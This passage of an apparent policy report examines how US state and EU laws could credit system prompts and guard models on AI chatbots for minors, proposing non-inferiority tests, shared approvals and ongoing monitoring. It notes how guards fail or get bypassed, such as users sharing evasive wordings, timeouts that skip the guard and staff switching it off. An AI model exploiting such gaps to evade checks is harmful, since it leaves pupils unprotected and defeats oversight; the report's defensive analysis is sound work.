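In the same month, Colorado passed a second law that is much more relevant to filters. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the official summary of House Bill 26-1263, describes duties for anyone who offers the public an AI system that mainly simulates human conversation. These duties also begin on 1 January 2027.

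An operator must estimate its users' ages. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must take "technically feasible measures" to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit content or statements that simulate emotional dependence. It also can't offer that user points or rewards for using the chatbot more. For users of every age, it needs a protocol for messages about suicide or self-harm, and it must report on that protocol to the Attorney General each year.

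The law appears to accept both prompts and filters, since each is a technically feasible measure. The summary mentions no exemption by size and no required level of performance. "Technically feasible" could be a demanding standard, because it refers to what technology can do, not what a firm can afford. Anyone can download a good guard model, so an operator could hardly claim that filtering sexual content was infeasible. But a downloaded guard is unlikely to have a category for a chatbot that tells a lonely fourteen-year-old how much it missed them, so the firm would have to write its own rule for emotional dependence.

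The state's draft rules are stricter about self-harm. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a method for measuring suicidal thoughts counts as evidence-based only if researchers have tested its reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the method identifies, and specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag. For a filter, these are the catch rate and one minus the false-alarm rate, so the draft requires both figures that an official needs to compare filters.

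However, the draft's examples are tools such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which professionals use to question a person directly. They were not designed to label messages in a homework chat. To qualify, a guard model with a self-harm category would need to be validated for this purpose, and a good average score published by its developer would not be enough. A twelve-person firm can't do that validation alone.

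The draft also defines repeated crisis indicators as signs of risk that recur throughout a user's interactions with the service. A filter that reads one message at a time can't detect this pattern. The firm would have to save each warning and link it to the pupil's account, which means storing very sensitive data about children.

Another definition could penalise careful firms. The draft counts an "alert" whenever an operator becomes aware, including through its own detection, of content that may break the law or the operator's own policies. In the earlier starting case, the tutoring firm's guard blocks 2,890 drafts a month, most of them harmless. If each one counted, the firm would record almost 35,000 alerts a year, while a competitor with no filter would record only its users' complaints. Anyone comparing firms by their alerts would need to know how each one detects problems.

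These details could all change. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October 2026, and the draft rules would take effect on the same date as the laws.

### Texas rewards looking for faults

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mainly bans deliberate misuse, such as deploying an AI system with intent to encourage self-harm. A firm whose only fault is a weak filter has no such intent, so most careless firms would not need a defence.

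Under the act, a firm escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback from others, through testing that includes deliberate attacks, or by following a state agency's guidelines. An internal review also counts, but only if the firm substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. Summaries often describe the act as protecting any firm that follows NIST's framework, but the firm must also discover the violation itself. If it does so through testing, it doesn't need to follow the framework.

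NIST's guidance, the *Generative AI Profile* (2024), suggests more than 200 actions, including the use of content filters, which may follow fixed rules or rely on a separate model. The profile sets no minimum for how much a filter should catch. A firm could substantially comply with the profile and still run a poor filter, although a firm that followed its advice on testing would probably discover the problem.

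Firms usually have a reason not to look for faults, because a written record of a fault can be used against them in court. Texas partly reverses that incentive by rewarding discovery. The tutoring firm could run the small test of 100 harmful and 100 borderline examples, knowing that finding a violation would help its defence.

### California's outside auditors

A California law of September 2026, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates independent verification organisations, which are auditors that a state agency has recognised as competent to assess AI risks. By January 2028, the agency must set the criteria for choosing them. The auditors may charge the firms they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls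 the framework voluntary, and the law's text doesn't require any firm to hire an auditor.

Lawmakers offered less credit in successive drafts. Suppose a pupil is hurt after following the chatbot's advice, and the family sues a firm that holds a certificate.

| Version | Effect of the certificate or audit in court |
|---|---|
| Early draft | A defence to liability |
| Later draft | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless the family proves otherwise |
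| Final law | The audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Under the early draft, the outcome would have depended heavily on the quality of the certificate, and the family could have lost because the auditor missed a serious fault. Under the final law, the family can show that the audit was shallow or out of date, and the court can take that into account, but the firm has less certainty.

Lawmakers also changed what an audit examines. One draft defined it as a check on whether a system meets minimum requirements for safety, reliability and security. The final law defines it as an assessment of the internal controls and processes a firm needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that the tutoring firm has a written procedure for monthly checks of its guard, but never measure how many harmful replies the guard catches. Inspectors of meat plants had the same difficulty with hazard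 plans. California's agency could still choose auditors who measure results, because it must consider the methods and metrics each applicant proposes.

### Which of these laws reach the tutoring firm

Suppose the firm has pupils in the EU and in all three states. Its chatbot writes text and explains homework, but makes no decisions about anyone.

| Law | Does it reach the chatbot? | Would a prompt or filter earn credit? |
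|---|---|---|
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes | Only if the firm adds images, video or audio | Yes, in full, if it works well enough |
| EU high-risk duties | Not for explaining homework | In part |
| EU code and modification guidelines | No | Not applicable |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No, if the firm has the right acceptable-use policy | No |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Probably | Yes, for several duties |
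| Texas act | Only if the firm intends harm | Hardly, since the defence rewards finding faults |
| California SB 813 | Only if the firm chooses an audit | Indirectly, as evidence of care |

Some EU duties apply whatever safeguards the firm uses. It must tell pupils that they are talking to a machine. It must also mark the chatbot's text as AI-generated in a form that software can read, and products already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The firm must give its staff some help in learning about AI, though the amended Act no longer requires them to reach a particular level.

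The high-risk duties could apply to the firm if its chatbot started marking students' work. They cover systems that educational institutions use to evaluate students, including when the results guide later learning. A chatbot that marks an essay and then picks the next exercise comes close to that description, especially if a school buys it. It is less clear whether a private tutoring company counts as an educational institution.

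The European Union also gives older systems a grace period. A high-risk product released before December 2027 is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. If a new safeguard counted as a significant change, a firm would have a reason not to add one. The Commission could remove that reason by stating that adding a filter does not end the grace period.

Colorado's chatbot law is the most likely to affect the firm soon. The draft rules treat a service as open to the public even if it requires a paid subscription. A company that sells homework help for teenagers can't plausibly claim it doesn't know its users are minors.

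The firm's best chance of avoiding the law is an exclusion for educational tools. The April version of the bill limited this exclusion to school settings. In May, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* widened it by removing the words "narrowly tailored", and added an exclusion for some chatbots that are only a feature of a larger program and aren't designed for emotional companionship. A tool has a good claim to the educational exclusion if a teacher assigns it in class, but a weaker one if it is a chatbot that pupils use alone at home late in the evening. A self-harm protocol also matters most for those pupils.

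## Setting who qualifies, for which risks and on what test

A regulator that gives credit for inference-time alignment must also decide which firms can claim it, how deployers and model makers divide the work, and what test a method must pass. These choices affect one another, since small firms that are eligible for the credit won't get it if they can't afford the test.

### Which firms can claim credit

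A rule could limit credit by headcount, by the number of people exposed, or by how severe the likely harm is. It could instead give credit to every firm that passes the test. The table applies each option to the tutoring firm and two other invented firms, using limits of 50 staff and one million replies a month.

| Firm | Replies a month | By headcount | By exposure | By severity | By passing the test |
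|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring firm, 12 staff | 200,000 | Yes | Yes | No, because of self-harm | If it passes |
| Companion app, 2 staff | 20 million | Yes | No | No | If it passes |
| Parts wholesaler, 300 staff | 5,000 | No | Yes | Yes | If it passes |

If 0.05% of each firm's replies are harmful, roughly the tutoring firm's rate with the guard described earlier, the companion app sends 10,000 harmful replies a month, the tutoring firm 100 and the wholesaler two or three. A headcount limit gives credit to the app and denies it to the wholesaler, which is the reverse of what safety requires. The limit also gives firms a reason to avoid hiring.

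The case for favouring small firms rests on their costs. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), recommend that firms list the ways a modified model could fail and rank each by its severity, its likelihood and how easy it would be to notice. They concede that their full approach could be prohibitive for small firms, which could instead think through the effects on everyone involved, follow an established code and fill in templates. They also say that small firms are generally no less liable for injuries than large ones, and they think this is right. Their argument therefore supports simpler risk assessments for small firms, but not weaker filters.

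Exposure, measured in replies, tracks potential harm much better than headcount does, and it is easy to measure because software already counts replies for billing. A popular product can cross the limit within days, when its staff are busiest, but a few months' grace would deal with that. The limit would also have to apply to the combined replies of companies with the same owner, or a firm could stay under it by splitting its product between two subsidiaries.

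Severity matters most but is the hardest to write into a rule. Williams and colleagues describe the trade-off for rules on modified models. Firms can easily check whether they meet specific criteria, such as an amount of computing, but these criteria go out of date. General criteria, such as "reason to believe" that a change creates unacceptable risk, last longer but leave firms unsure whether they meet them. For chatbots, a regulator could list a few uses that always count as sensitive, such as services for children, health advice and companionship, and add others as it learns of them.

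Giving credit to everyone who passes avoids these boundary problems, but it lets a rich bank stop at a guard model when it could afford more. The regulator can deal with this by making the test stricter for firms with more users or more sensitive uses. A firm's size would then affect only the paperwork and who pays for the testing. This seems the best option, provided a small firm can pass without paying for a large test of its own.

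### Sharing the duty with model makers

A regulator could require model makers to supply safeguards that they have already tested, instead of crediting thousands of deployers. Hacker and Holweg defend duties on makers with a principle from the economics of law, that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If 1,000 deployers each spend $4,000 on a test, the total is $4 million. A maker could run one much better test for $1 million.

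Duties on makers would build on existing work, since many makers already monitor use, restrict some modifications and account for later changes when they assess a model's risks. Williams and colleagues would start with makers but see several problems. The regulator may be unable to act against a deployer that makes a model dangerous. Makers worried about liability may forbid useful modifications or keep customers' conversations for long periods. Many of the possible duties are also impractical for open-weight models, because makers can't control what people do with downloaded copies. For example, the maker of the tutoring firm's model could publish a tested guard alongside the weights, but it couldn't make the firm use it.

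Deployers therefore need some duties of their own. Williams and colleagues sketch a narrow set for firms that modify an already regulated model. These would apply only if a firm knowingly altered the safeguards significantly, or had other reason to believe its changes could have made the risk unacceptable. The firm would then have to register and show either that its changes didn't create an unacceptable risk or that it had added enough protection to offset them.

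This is a form of credit, since a firm that had weakened a model's refusals could make up for it with a good guard. But the tutoring firm, which adds a guard and removes nothing, would probably have no duties under the scheme, and neither would a competitor that used the same model without a guard. The scheme is meant to stop firms from making models less safe, so it doesn't help when the original model wasn't safe enough for teenagers.

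Hacker and Holweg propose that the maker test the original model and the modifier repeat the same tests on its own version, so that any difference shows the effect of the modification. In one of their examples, a firm builds a chatbot that judges who is eligible for car insurance, and the chatbot discriminates. The maker is ultimately responsible if the original model also discriminates; otherwise, the firm that modified it is.

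Inference-time methods suit this comparison because the tutoring firm can turn off its prompt and guard and run the original model again. If a firm rents its model, though, the seller may have withdrawn the old version. Hacker and Holweg propose that makers voluntarily deposit reference copies of their models in a repository. A new law could then let courts presume that the original model was at fault if its maker had not deposited a copy.

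The comparison works less well for small firms. Hacker and Holweg would hold the maker liable only if the original model produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases. A firm that can afford only a small test will often fail to show this, even when the original model had the fault. The maker's tests are also general, so the modifier must add tests for its own setting, as Hacker and Holweg recommend.

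They classify a change to the system prompt as generally too minor to make a firm responsible for the model, and their proposal would exempt minor changes from pre-release testing. That is reasonable for deciding who counts as the maker, but it should not apply to credit. A firm that claims credit for a prompt is claiming that the prompt makes an important difference to safety, and it should have to show that.

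A workable rule would make the developer of the model or guard responsible for the expensive general test, and the deployer responsible for installing the safeguard correctly and checking it on its own product.

### How a non-inferiority test works

The general test has to show that a cheap method is good enough, for example by comparing a model that uses it with one that a competent developer has fine-tuned for safety. Medical researchers make a similar comparison in non-inferiority trials, which they use when a new drug is easier to take than the standard one but may be slightly less effective. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) gives US drug companies guidance on using such trials to show that a drug works. A draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency also covers "non-inferiority of risk profiles", which is closer to comparing rates of harmful replies.

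Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, explain that a non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof. Instead of starting from the assumption that two treatments are equal, as an ordinary test does, it starts from the assumption that the new one is unacceptably worse, and researchers must produce enough data to reject that.

1. The regulator sets a margin, the largest acceptable increase in the harmful-reply rate.
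2. The tester sends the same kinds of prompts to the cheap method and to the fine-tuned reference.
3. The tester calculates the difference between their harmful-reply rates, with a confidence interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.
4. The cheap method passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

Data from *SafeStart* (2026) show how this differs from testing for a significant difference. The study examined running a model with less computation by using fewer of its specialised components, called experts, for each token. The last column applies a one-point margin to its results.

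| Experts in use | Harmful replies | Change, in points | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (original) | 1.27% | | | |
| 6 | 1.27% | 0.00 | −0.64 to 0.64 | Pass |
| 4 | 2.54% | +1.27 | 0.00 to 2.54 | Fail |
| 2 | 31.57% | +30.30 | 26.06 to 34.75 | Fail |

With four experts, the harmful-reply rate doubled, but the increase wasn't statistically significant on a standard test. A firm could truthfully report "no significant increase in harm" and still fail the non-inferiority test, because the data can't rule out an increase of 2.5 points.

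Those figures come from Llama Guard 3, and the same study shows how much the result depends on the classifier used to judge the replies. With two experts, the increase was 30.30 points under Llama Guard 3 but only 1.48 under a different classifier. Nearly half of the replies that Llama Guard newly marked as harmful were degenerate text. The regulator therefore has to fix the classifier in advance, so that developers can't pick whichever one gives the better result, and have people check a sample of its decisions.

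### Choosing the margin and the reference

Schumi and Wittes describe a method for setting the margin that starts with how much the standard treatment achieves. Suppose earlier tests found that the bare model gave harmful replies to 7% of the prompts and the fine-tuned reference to 2%. Fine-tuning reduced the rate by about five percentage points, but the low end of the confidence interval is four. To be cautious, the regulator uses four and decides that an inference-time method must keep at least three-quarters of that benefit. The method may therefore lose at most one point, which is the margin.

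Even a margin of one percentage point is generous here. It would accept a method that gave harmful replies to almost 3% of the prompts, about 50% more than the reference. If the reference's rate were 0.5%, the same margin would allow three times as many harmful replies. The regulator should therefore set the margin in proportion to the reference's rate. It should also set a ceiling that no method may exceed, because some references perform poorly. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, 26.7% of one kind of attack still succeeded against Vicuna after fine-tuning, so matching that rate would be little evidence that a method is safe.

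Careless testing makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Schumi and Wittes give the extreme case of a trial that accidentally puts half of each group on each treatment, so the two groups get similar results and the new drug looks as good as the old one. Easy prompts have the same effect in chatbot tests. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a database entry on a widely used set of 100 blunt harmful requests, describes the set as saturated, meaning that models now do so well on it that their scores hardly differ. A weak guard and an excellent one could both score close to 100%. The tester can detect this by also running the bare model. If the bare model does nearly as well as the reference, the test is too easy to show anything.

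Protection can also decline with each approval if a regulator approves method B because it is at most one point worse than A, then C because it is at most one point worse than B. Schumi and Wittes call this "biocreep". In the example above, five such steps could bring the harmful-reply rate from 2% back to 7%, the rate with no protection. Comparing every new method with the original reference, or a better one, prevents this.

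### How many prompts the test needs

When different prompts go to each system, the number needed for each is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / m²

where p and q are the expected harmful-reply rates of the two systems and m is the margin. The number 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing a method that is worse by the full margin. The number 0.842 gives a method that is truly as good as the reference an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. With 2% harmful replies from both systems and a one-point margin, n is about 2,400.

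| Margin | Prompts for each system | Cost of reading every reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 610 | $2,400 |
| 1 point | 2,400 | $9,700 |
| Half a point | 9,700 | $38,800 |

The costs assume two minutes a reply and $60 an hour, as before. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian veterinary research institute, lists 80% power as the usual target and 90% for studies meant to settle a question. At 90% power, a one-point margin needs about 3,400 prompts for each system.

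Sending the same prompts to both systems can reduce these numbers. What matters then is d, the share of prompts on which one system gives a harmful reply and the other doesn't:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

If the two systems disagree on 1% of prompts, about 620 prompts are enough. In *SafeStart*, the original model and the six-expert version disagreed on only two prompts out of 472, which is why the interval was so narrow. A guard and a fine-tuned model work very differently and will probably fail on different prompts, so the number of prompts needed may not fall by much. If their failures are unrelated, they disagree on about 3.9% of prompts and the test needs 2,400 prompts again.

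A simpler test counts failures without using the reference. If the true harmful-reply rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no harmful replies to 300 independent prompts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero failures in 300 prompts therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. Zero failures in 3,000 shows that it is below about 0.1%. Reading the replies would cost $600 for 300 prompts and $6,000 for 3,000.

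Independence matters because developers often make a large test by translating or rewording a small set of requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, treats versions of the same request as a family because they share its content. If 300 prompts came from 30 originals and every version of an original got the same result, the test would provide only as much evidence as 30 independent prompts. Zero failures would show only that the failure rate was below about 10%.

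A clean result also applies only to the kinds of prompts in the test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, the model used to price the tutoring firm's chatbot. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 harmful prompts in English, but 35 unsafe replies to 375 prompts (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An English test alone would therefore have been misleading for a pupil who writes in Bengali. The experiment took two hours on one laptop, so checking another language needn't be expensive.

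### Adding a limit on false refusals

The test must also limit false refusals, which some safety methods greatly increase. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), a thesis, compares two inference-time methods on an old Llama 2 model. Both reduced harmful replies, but SafeInfer, the thesis's own method, raised the false refusal rate from about 18% to about 20%, while SafeDecoding raised it to about 80%.

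The thesis measured this with XSTest, a set of prompts including harmless questions that sound dangerous. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* lists 450 items and marks the test as saturated too. A regulator would need new questions, ideally like those real users ask.

The limit can be a second non-inferiority test with its own margin. If both systems refuse 10% of borderline harmless questions and the margin is five points, the formula gives about 450 questions for each system. This test needs fewer questions than the first because its margin is wider.

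Requiring both tests makes it harder for a good method to pass. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, a method that truly matches the reference passes both only 64% of the time. Raising the power of each test to 90% increases this to 81%. The two tests together then need about 3,360 harmful prompts and 620 harmless ones for each system, which makes nearly 8,000 replies in all and would cost $15,900 to read.

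### Approving a guard once for many firms

This test would be too expensive to make sense for the tutoring firm. The firm would also have to build the fine-tuned reference, which would add about $8,000. Including the prompt and guard, the first year would cost $28,100, three times as much as fine-tuning the chatbot without the comparison.

A regulator can spare small firms this cost by approving a guard model and its settings once. The approval then covers any firm that installs the guard as tested. If 1,000 firms use it, the $15,900 comes to about $16 each.

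Shops that accept payment cards already have such an arrangement. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) sets out how merchants must protect card details, and card companies and merchants' banks enforce it. A merchant that uses an approved encryption product to keep readable card numbers off its computers can fill in the *Self-Assessment Questionnaire P2PE and Attestation of Compliance* (2024), which covers only 3 of the standard's 12 groups of requirements. The requirements in that questionnaire end on page 16, while those in the council's full merchant questionnaire run to page 101.

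To use the short form, the merchant must process all its payments through the approved product, keep no other electronic card data and follow every control in the product's manual. A product whose approval has expired no longer counts as validated.

American medical testing shows that a test can deserve its approval and still be unreliable where people use it. According to *Good Laboratory Practices for Waived Testing Sites*, a doctor's office can run certain simple, low-risk tests with no routine oversight. The *Self-Assessment Checklist for Good Testing Practices*, from the US public health agency CDC, lists the site's only duties as enrolling, paying fees and following the manufacturer's current instructions. When CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, visited about 460 small laboratories, it found that 32% didn't have the current instructions and 32% didn't carry out the required quality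 control. CLN, a laboratory-medicine publication, cites a 2001 finding that half of the laboratories doing such tests either lacked the instructions or didn't follow them.

A regulator could catch misuse of a guard by making automatic reports of its version and blocking threshold a condition of inheriting approval.

Unlike encryption, which protects every card number equally well, a guard's results depend on what people write and how often the main model drafts harmful replies. An approval should therefore specify the languages and product types it covers, and the main models or maximum rate of harmful drafts for which it is valid.

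The firm would also run the small test proposed earlier, with 100 harmful and 100 borderline harmless examples, but it shouldn't choose the examples itself. The payment-card standard requires an assessor to select samples without influence from the firm under assessment. A regulator could apply the same principle by supplying examples for each trade.

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, describes the need for such approvals in *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*. A local authority choosing between two chatbots has no official list to consult, and data-protection rules often prevent it from sending sensitive conversations to an outside service for testing.

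Britain is building an approval scheme for a related kind of tool. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a service to use accredited technology to find terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. Ofcom's *Draft minimum standards of accuracy* explains that Ofcom, or a body it appoints, accredits tools that meet minimum standards. The government published the final standards, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*, in September 2026.

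MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom chose audit-based accreditation and rejected mandatory independent testing. In earlier consultation documents, Ofcom had described independent tests that would use both illegal and harmless material, try to avoid data that developers had already seen, and be updated regularly. Independent tests of those tools are unusually difficult because much of the illegal material is a crime to possess. Most of the prompts for testing a homework chatbot's guard, however, are legal to write and store. A regulator approving guards should therefore insist on independent tests, since an audit might examine only a developer's own evidence.

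### Replacing a required measure with another

Some firms will want credit for a method that isn't on any list. The payment-card standard handles this through compensating controls, which are substitutes for a measure that a firm can't adopt. The firm must document a genuine technical or business constraint. The substitute must match the "intent and rigor" of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence and address any extra risk from not meeting that requirement. The firm records how it tested the substitute and how it will maintain it, and the assessor reviews it every year.

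A firm also can't count a measure it already has to take. The standard gives the example of a company that sends administrators' passwords unencrypted. Requiring complex passwords doesn't make up for this, because a thief who intercepts one can still read it, and the standard requires complex passwords anyway. Similarly, if an AI rule required both refusal training and a guard, a deployer couldn't offer the guard as a substitute for the training.

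The condition about constraints would sort deployers differently from a headcount limit. A large bank that rents a closed model can't retrain it, so it has a clear technical constraint. The tutoring firm can retrain its model for only about $5,000 a year more than a guard would cost, which might not count as a business constraint. Compensating controls would therefore help the bank more than the kind of firm most people have in mind when they ask for relief.

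The standard also has a customised approach, which lets a firm meet a requirement's objective in its own way. The firm analyses the risk and tests its own control, and an assessor then designs further tests of that control. The approach is meant for organisations with mature risk management, and firms that assess themselves can't use it. A similar approach would suit a specialist company that wanted credit for activation steering, but the tutoring firm would be much better off with an approved guard.

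### Harms that the test cannot settle

Some harms are too rare to measure this way. Ruling out a rate above one harmful reply in 100,000 would mean checking 300,000 replies, at a cost of $600,000, and finding no harmful ones. Even at one in 100,000, the tutoring firm would send 24 harmful replies a year.

A system may only rarely give a suicidal pupil a dangerous reply. A small firm can write 100 realistic messages about self-harm and measure how many its system handles well, but it can't learn from them how often real pupils will get a bad reply. A regulator should require this test and also a fixed response that doesn't depend on the system's average performance, such as showing a helpline number and alerting a trained adult.

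Other harms are too severe for any margin to be acceptable. If a chatbot helps one person make a biological weapon, the harm is no smaller because the fine-tuned reference would have failed almost as often. A determined attacker also doesn't send a random sample of prompts, and can use software to try thousands of times. Williams and colleagues note that duties aimed at catastrophic misuse will differ from those aimed at accidental harm. One of their examples is a ban on fine-tuning a model with data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

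The model's maker should bear the main duties for preventing catastrophic misuse, because it can remove dangerous material from the training data, have specialists attack the model before release and decide whether to release the weights. A deployer's guard should still block requests for help with such misuse, but passing a non-inferiority test shouldn't relieve anyone of a duty to prevent it.

A test of single replies can also miss harm that builds up over time. Each message may look harmless even as a lonely teenager comes to depend on the chatbot. Such a test can miss discrimination too, which may appear only when someone compares the replies given to two similar people.

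### The rule applied to the tutoring firm

Under a rule built from these choices, the tutoring firm could claim credit whatever its size. Its pupils are minors, so its product would count as sensitive and the firm would need a guard approved for teenagers. It would install the listed version at the listed threshold, let the software report both, and run the small test on the regulator's tutoring examples. The guard, the prompt and the test would cost about $4,700 in the first year.

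Suppose the guard catches only 70 of the 100 harmful examples, when its approval was based on a 90% catch rate. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, so the firm shouldn't receive credit yet. If the failures all involve school vocabulary, the firm could add an instruction to its prompt, but they might instead show that the guard is unsuitable for homework. If many pupils write in Bengali, the firm would need another 100 harmful examples in that language, which would cost $200 to check.

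Passing the test would satisfy the firm's duty to have safeguards against common harms, such as explicit content or advice on buying drugs. For self-harm, the firm would also need the fixed response and an adult to receive the alerts. To enforce its own rule against discussing a pupil's diet, the firm would write an instruction and try it in a few long conversations. In a lawsuit, the approval would be evidence of care but wouldn't decide the case, as with California's audits.

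## Checking that the protection lasts

The tutoring firm's test result covers its chatbot only as it was on the day of the test. If someone changes the model, the prompt or the filter a week later, the firm still has credit for a version it no longer uses. A rule that accepts inference-time methods therefore needs to require checks after approval. Over a year, these checks can cost a small firm about as much as the method itself.

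### How an approved measure stops working

Suppose the firm has passed with a system prompt and a guard that catches 90% of harmful drafts. Its protection could still fail without anyone intending harm.

The model may change. The seller of a rented model can update it without changing its name, and a firm that uses open weights may switch to a newer model that is better at mathematics. If 2% of the new model's drafts were harmful instead of 0.5%, the same guard would let through 400 harmful replies a month instead of 100.

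An employee who shortens the prompt to save tokens could delete the line about self-harm. The chatbot would seem normal until a pupil sent a message about self-harm.

Someone may also switch the guard off, probably because of slow replies or complaints about blocked homework more than the expense, since its computing costs the firm only about $480 a year. The software can also bypass the guard automatically if it lets a reply through whenever the guard takes too long. Pupils would then lose the protection during the evening rush, when most of them are online.

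The product may also stay the same while its users or their behaviour change. The firm might open the chatbot to eleven-year-olds, or a pupil might find a wording that gets past the guard and share it with the class.

Fine-tuning is vulnerable to most of the same changes, though to different degrees.

| What changes | How it shows | Effect on a prompt or guard | Effect on fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
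| The model | Stored test prompts get different replies | The guard carries over, but the prompt may work less well | Lost with the old model |
| The prompt | Its text no longer matches the approved copy | Can remove the prompt's protection at once | Mostly survives |
| The guard's switch or threshold | Blocked replies fall towards zero | Lost at once | Unaffected |
| The users | New ages, languages or topics in real conversations | May fail on unfamiliar requests | May fail on unfamiliar requests |
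| The kinds of misuse | User reports, or many accounts sending similar odd requests | The firm can add a rule within hours | The firm needs new examples and another training run |

Fine-tuning is harder to switch off than inference-time alignment, but if it is stored in an adapter, which is a separate file, staff can run the model without it. Replacing the model also removes fine-tuning, and further training can weaken it, so neither kind of protection should keep its credit indefinitely.

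### What official guidance recommends

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published a five-step process for evaluating safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) asks a developer to:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and who might try to get round them.
2. Describe the safeguards, including "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective over time.
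3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders producing or assessing some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards are good enough and will stay so.

Under this process, a good test result is not enough without a plan to repeat the test. For the tutoring firm, the guard would be the main safeguard, and an alarm that sounds when the guard stops would be a maintenance safeguard.

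The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a later example that covers what to do between tests. A hypothetical developer hires people to attack its safeguards, measures how much effort they need to get past them, and uses that to estimate the risk of real misuse. After release, it keeps updating the estimate, for instance by paying people who report new ways round the safeguards. If the risk passes a limit chosen in advance, the developer strengthens the safeguards or changes how it offers the model.

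The institute wrote both documents for the largest developers, with deliberate misuse in mind. A twelve-person firm can't pay for a standing team of attackers, but the developer of a widely used guard could pay for one on behalf of everyone who installs it. The firm can still copy the practice of deciding beforehand how to respond to each result.

American officials have since looked at how firms monitor AI products in practice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring, that it was often unclear what to measure, and that nobody had settled what to do when a measurement looked wrong. They also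 struggled to keep up with vendors' frequent releases and to hire people who could oversee the work.

Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question. An official writing a credit rule can therefore cite good authority for requiring repeated checks, but must choose the intervals, sample sizes and limits with little guidance. The choices below rest mostly on arithmetic.

### The checks, from version record to expiry date

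A firm should start by recording exactly what it tested. The record should include the model's version, the guard's version and threshold, the full text of the prompt and the settings that control how the software picks tokens. For each file it holds, the firm can also store a hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A firm that rents its model can record only the version name and the date for the model itself, so it will sometimes learn of an update from a change in the chatbot's behaviour.

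The rule should then state which changes require a new test. Firms would avoid making improvements if every edit required one, but the record would have little purpose if no edit did.

| Change | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Looser threshold, or a different guard | Repeat the small test before release |
| Stricter threshold, or a new blocking rule | Release it at once, then test for false refusals |
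| New or further trained model | Repeat the small test before release |
| Edit to a safety instruction | Repeat the test conversations, including long ones |
| Other edits to the prompt | Rely on the automatic checks |
| New language, age group or use | Test examples written for it |

A firm should be free to tighten its protection immediately, because a pupil's report of a dangerous reply shouldn't have to wait for paperwork.

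Scheduled tests need two sets of prompts. One is a fixed set that the firm keeps and reuses, so that a change in the results indicates a change in the system. The simplest version is 100 stored texts, half harmful and half harmless, that the firm runs through the guard every day. The same guard at the same threshold should label them almost identically each time, so someone needs to read them only when the labels change. At the prices used earlier, a year of daily runs would cost about $7. The texts must pass through the same software as pupils' replies, because otherwise the guard could label them correctly while the product failed to act on the labels.

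Frequent checks matter because they shorten the time a failure goes unnoticed. If a failure is equally likely to start on any day, it lasts on average half the interval between checks. Without its guard, the tutoring firm would send about 900 extra harmful replies a month. With yearly checks, it would send an average of about 5,400 of them before anyone noticed, compared with 450 with monthly checks and 15 with daily checks.

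To check whether the firm has adjusted its product to suit the fixed set, the regulator needs a hidden set with new prompts each time. Suppose the guard caught 90 of 100 harmful examples at approval, and the regulator investigates whenever it catches 84 or fewer of 100 new ones. A guard that still catches 90% would trigger a needless investigation about 4% of the time. The regulator would detect a fall to 80% about 87% of the time, but a fall to 85% only about 43% of the time. A small hidden test is therefore much better at finding large failures than gradual decline.

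Both sets cover only the questions somebody thought to include, so the firm also has to read real conversations. With the guard working, a random sample of 50 replies would include a harmful one only about 2.5% of the time, so random reading is more useful for noticing new topics, languages and age groups. To find mistakes, the firm should also read replies that scored just below the blocking threshold.

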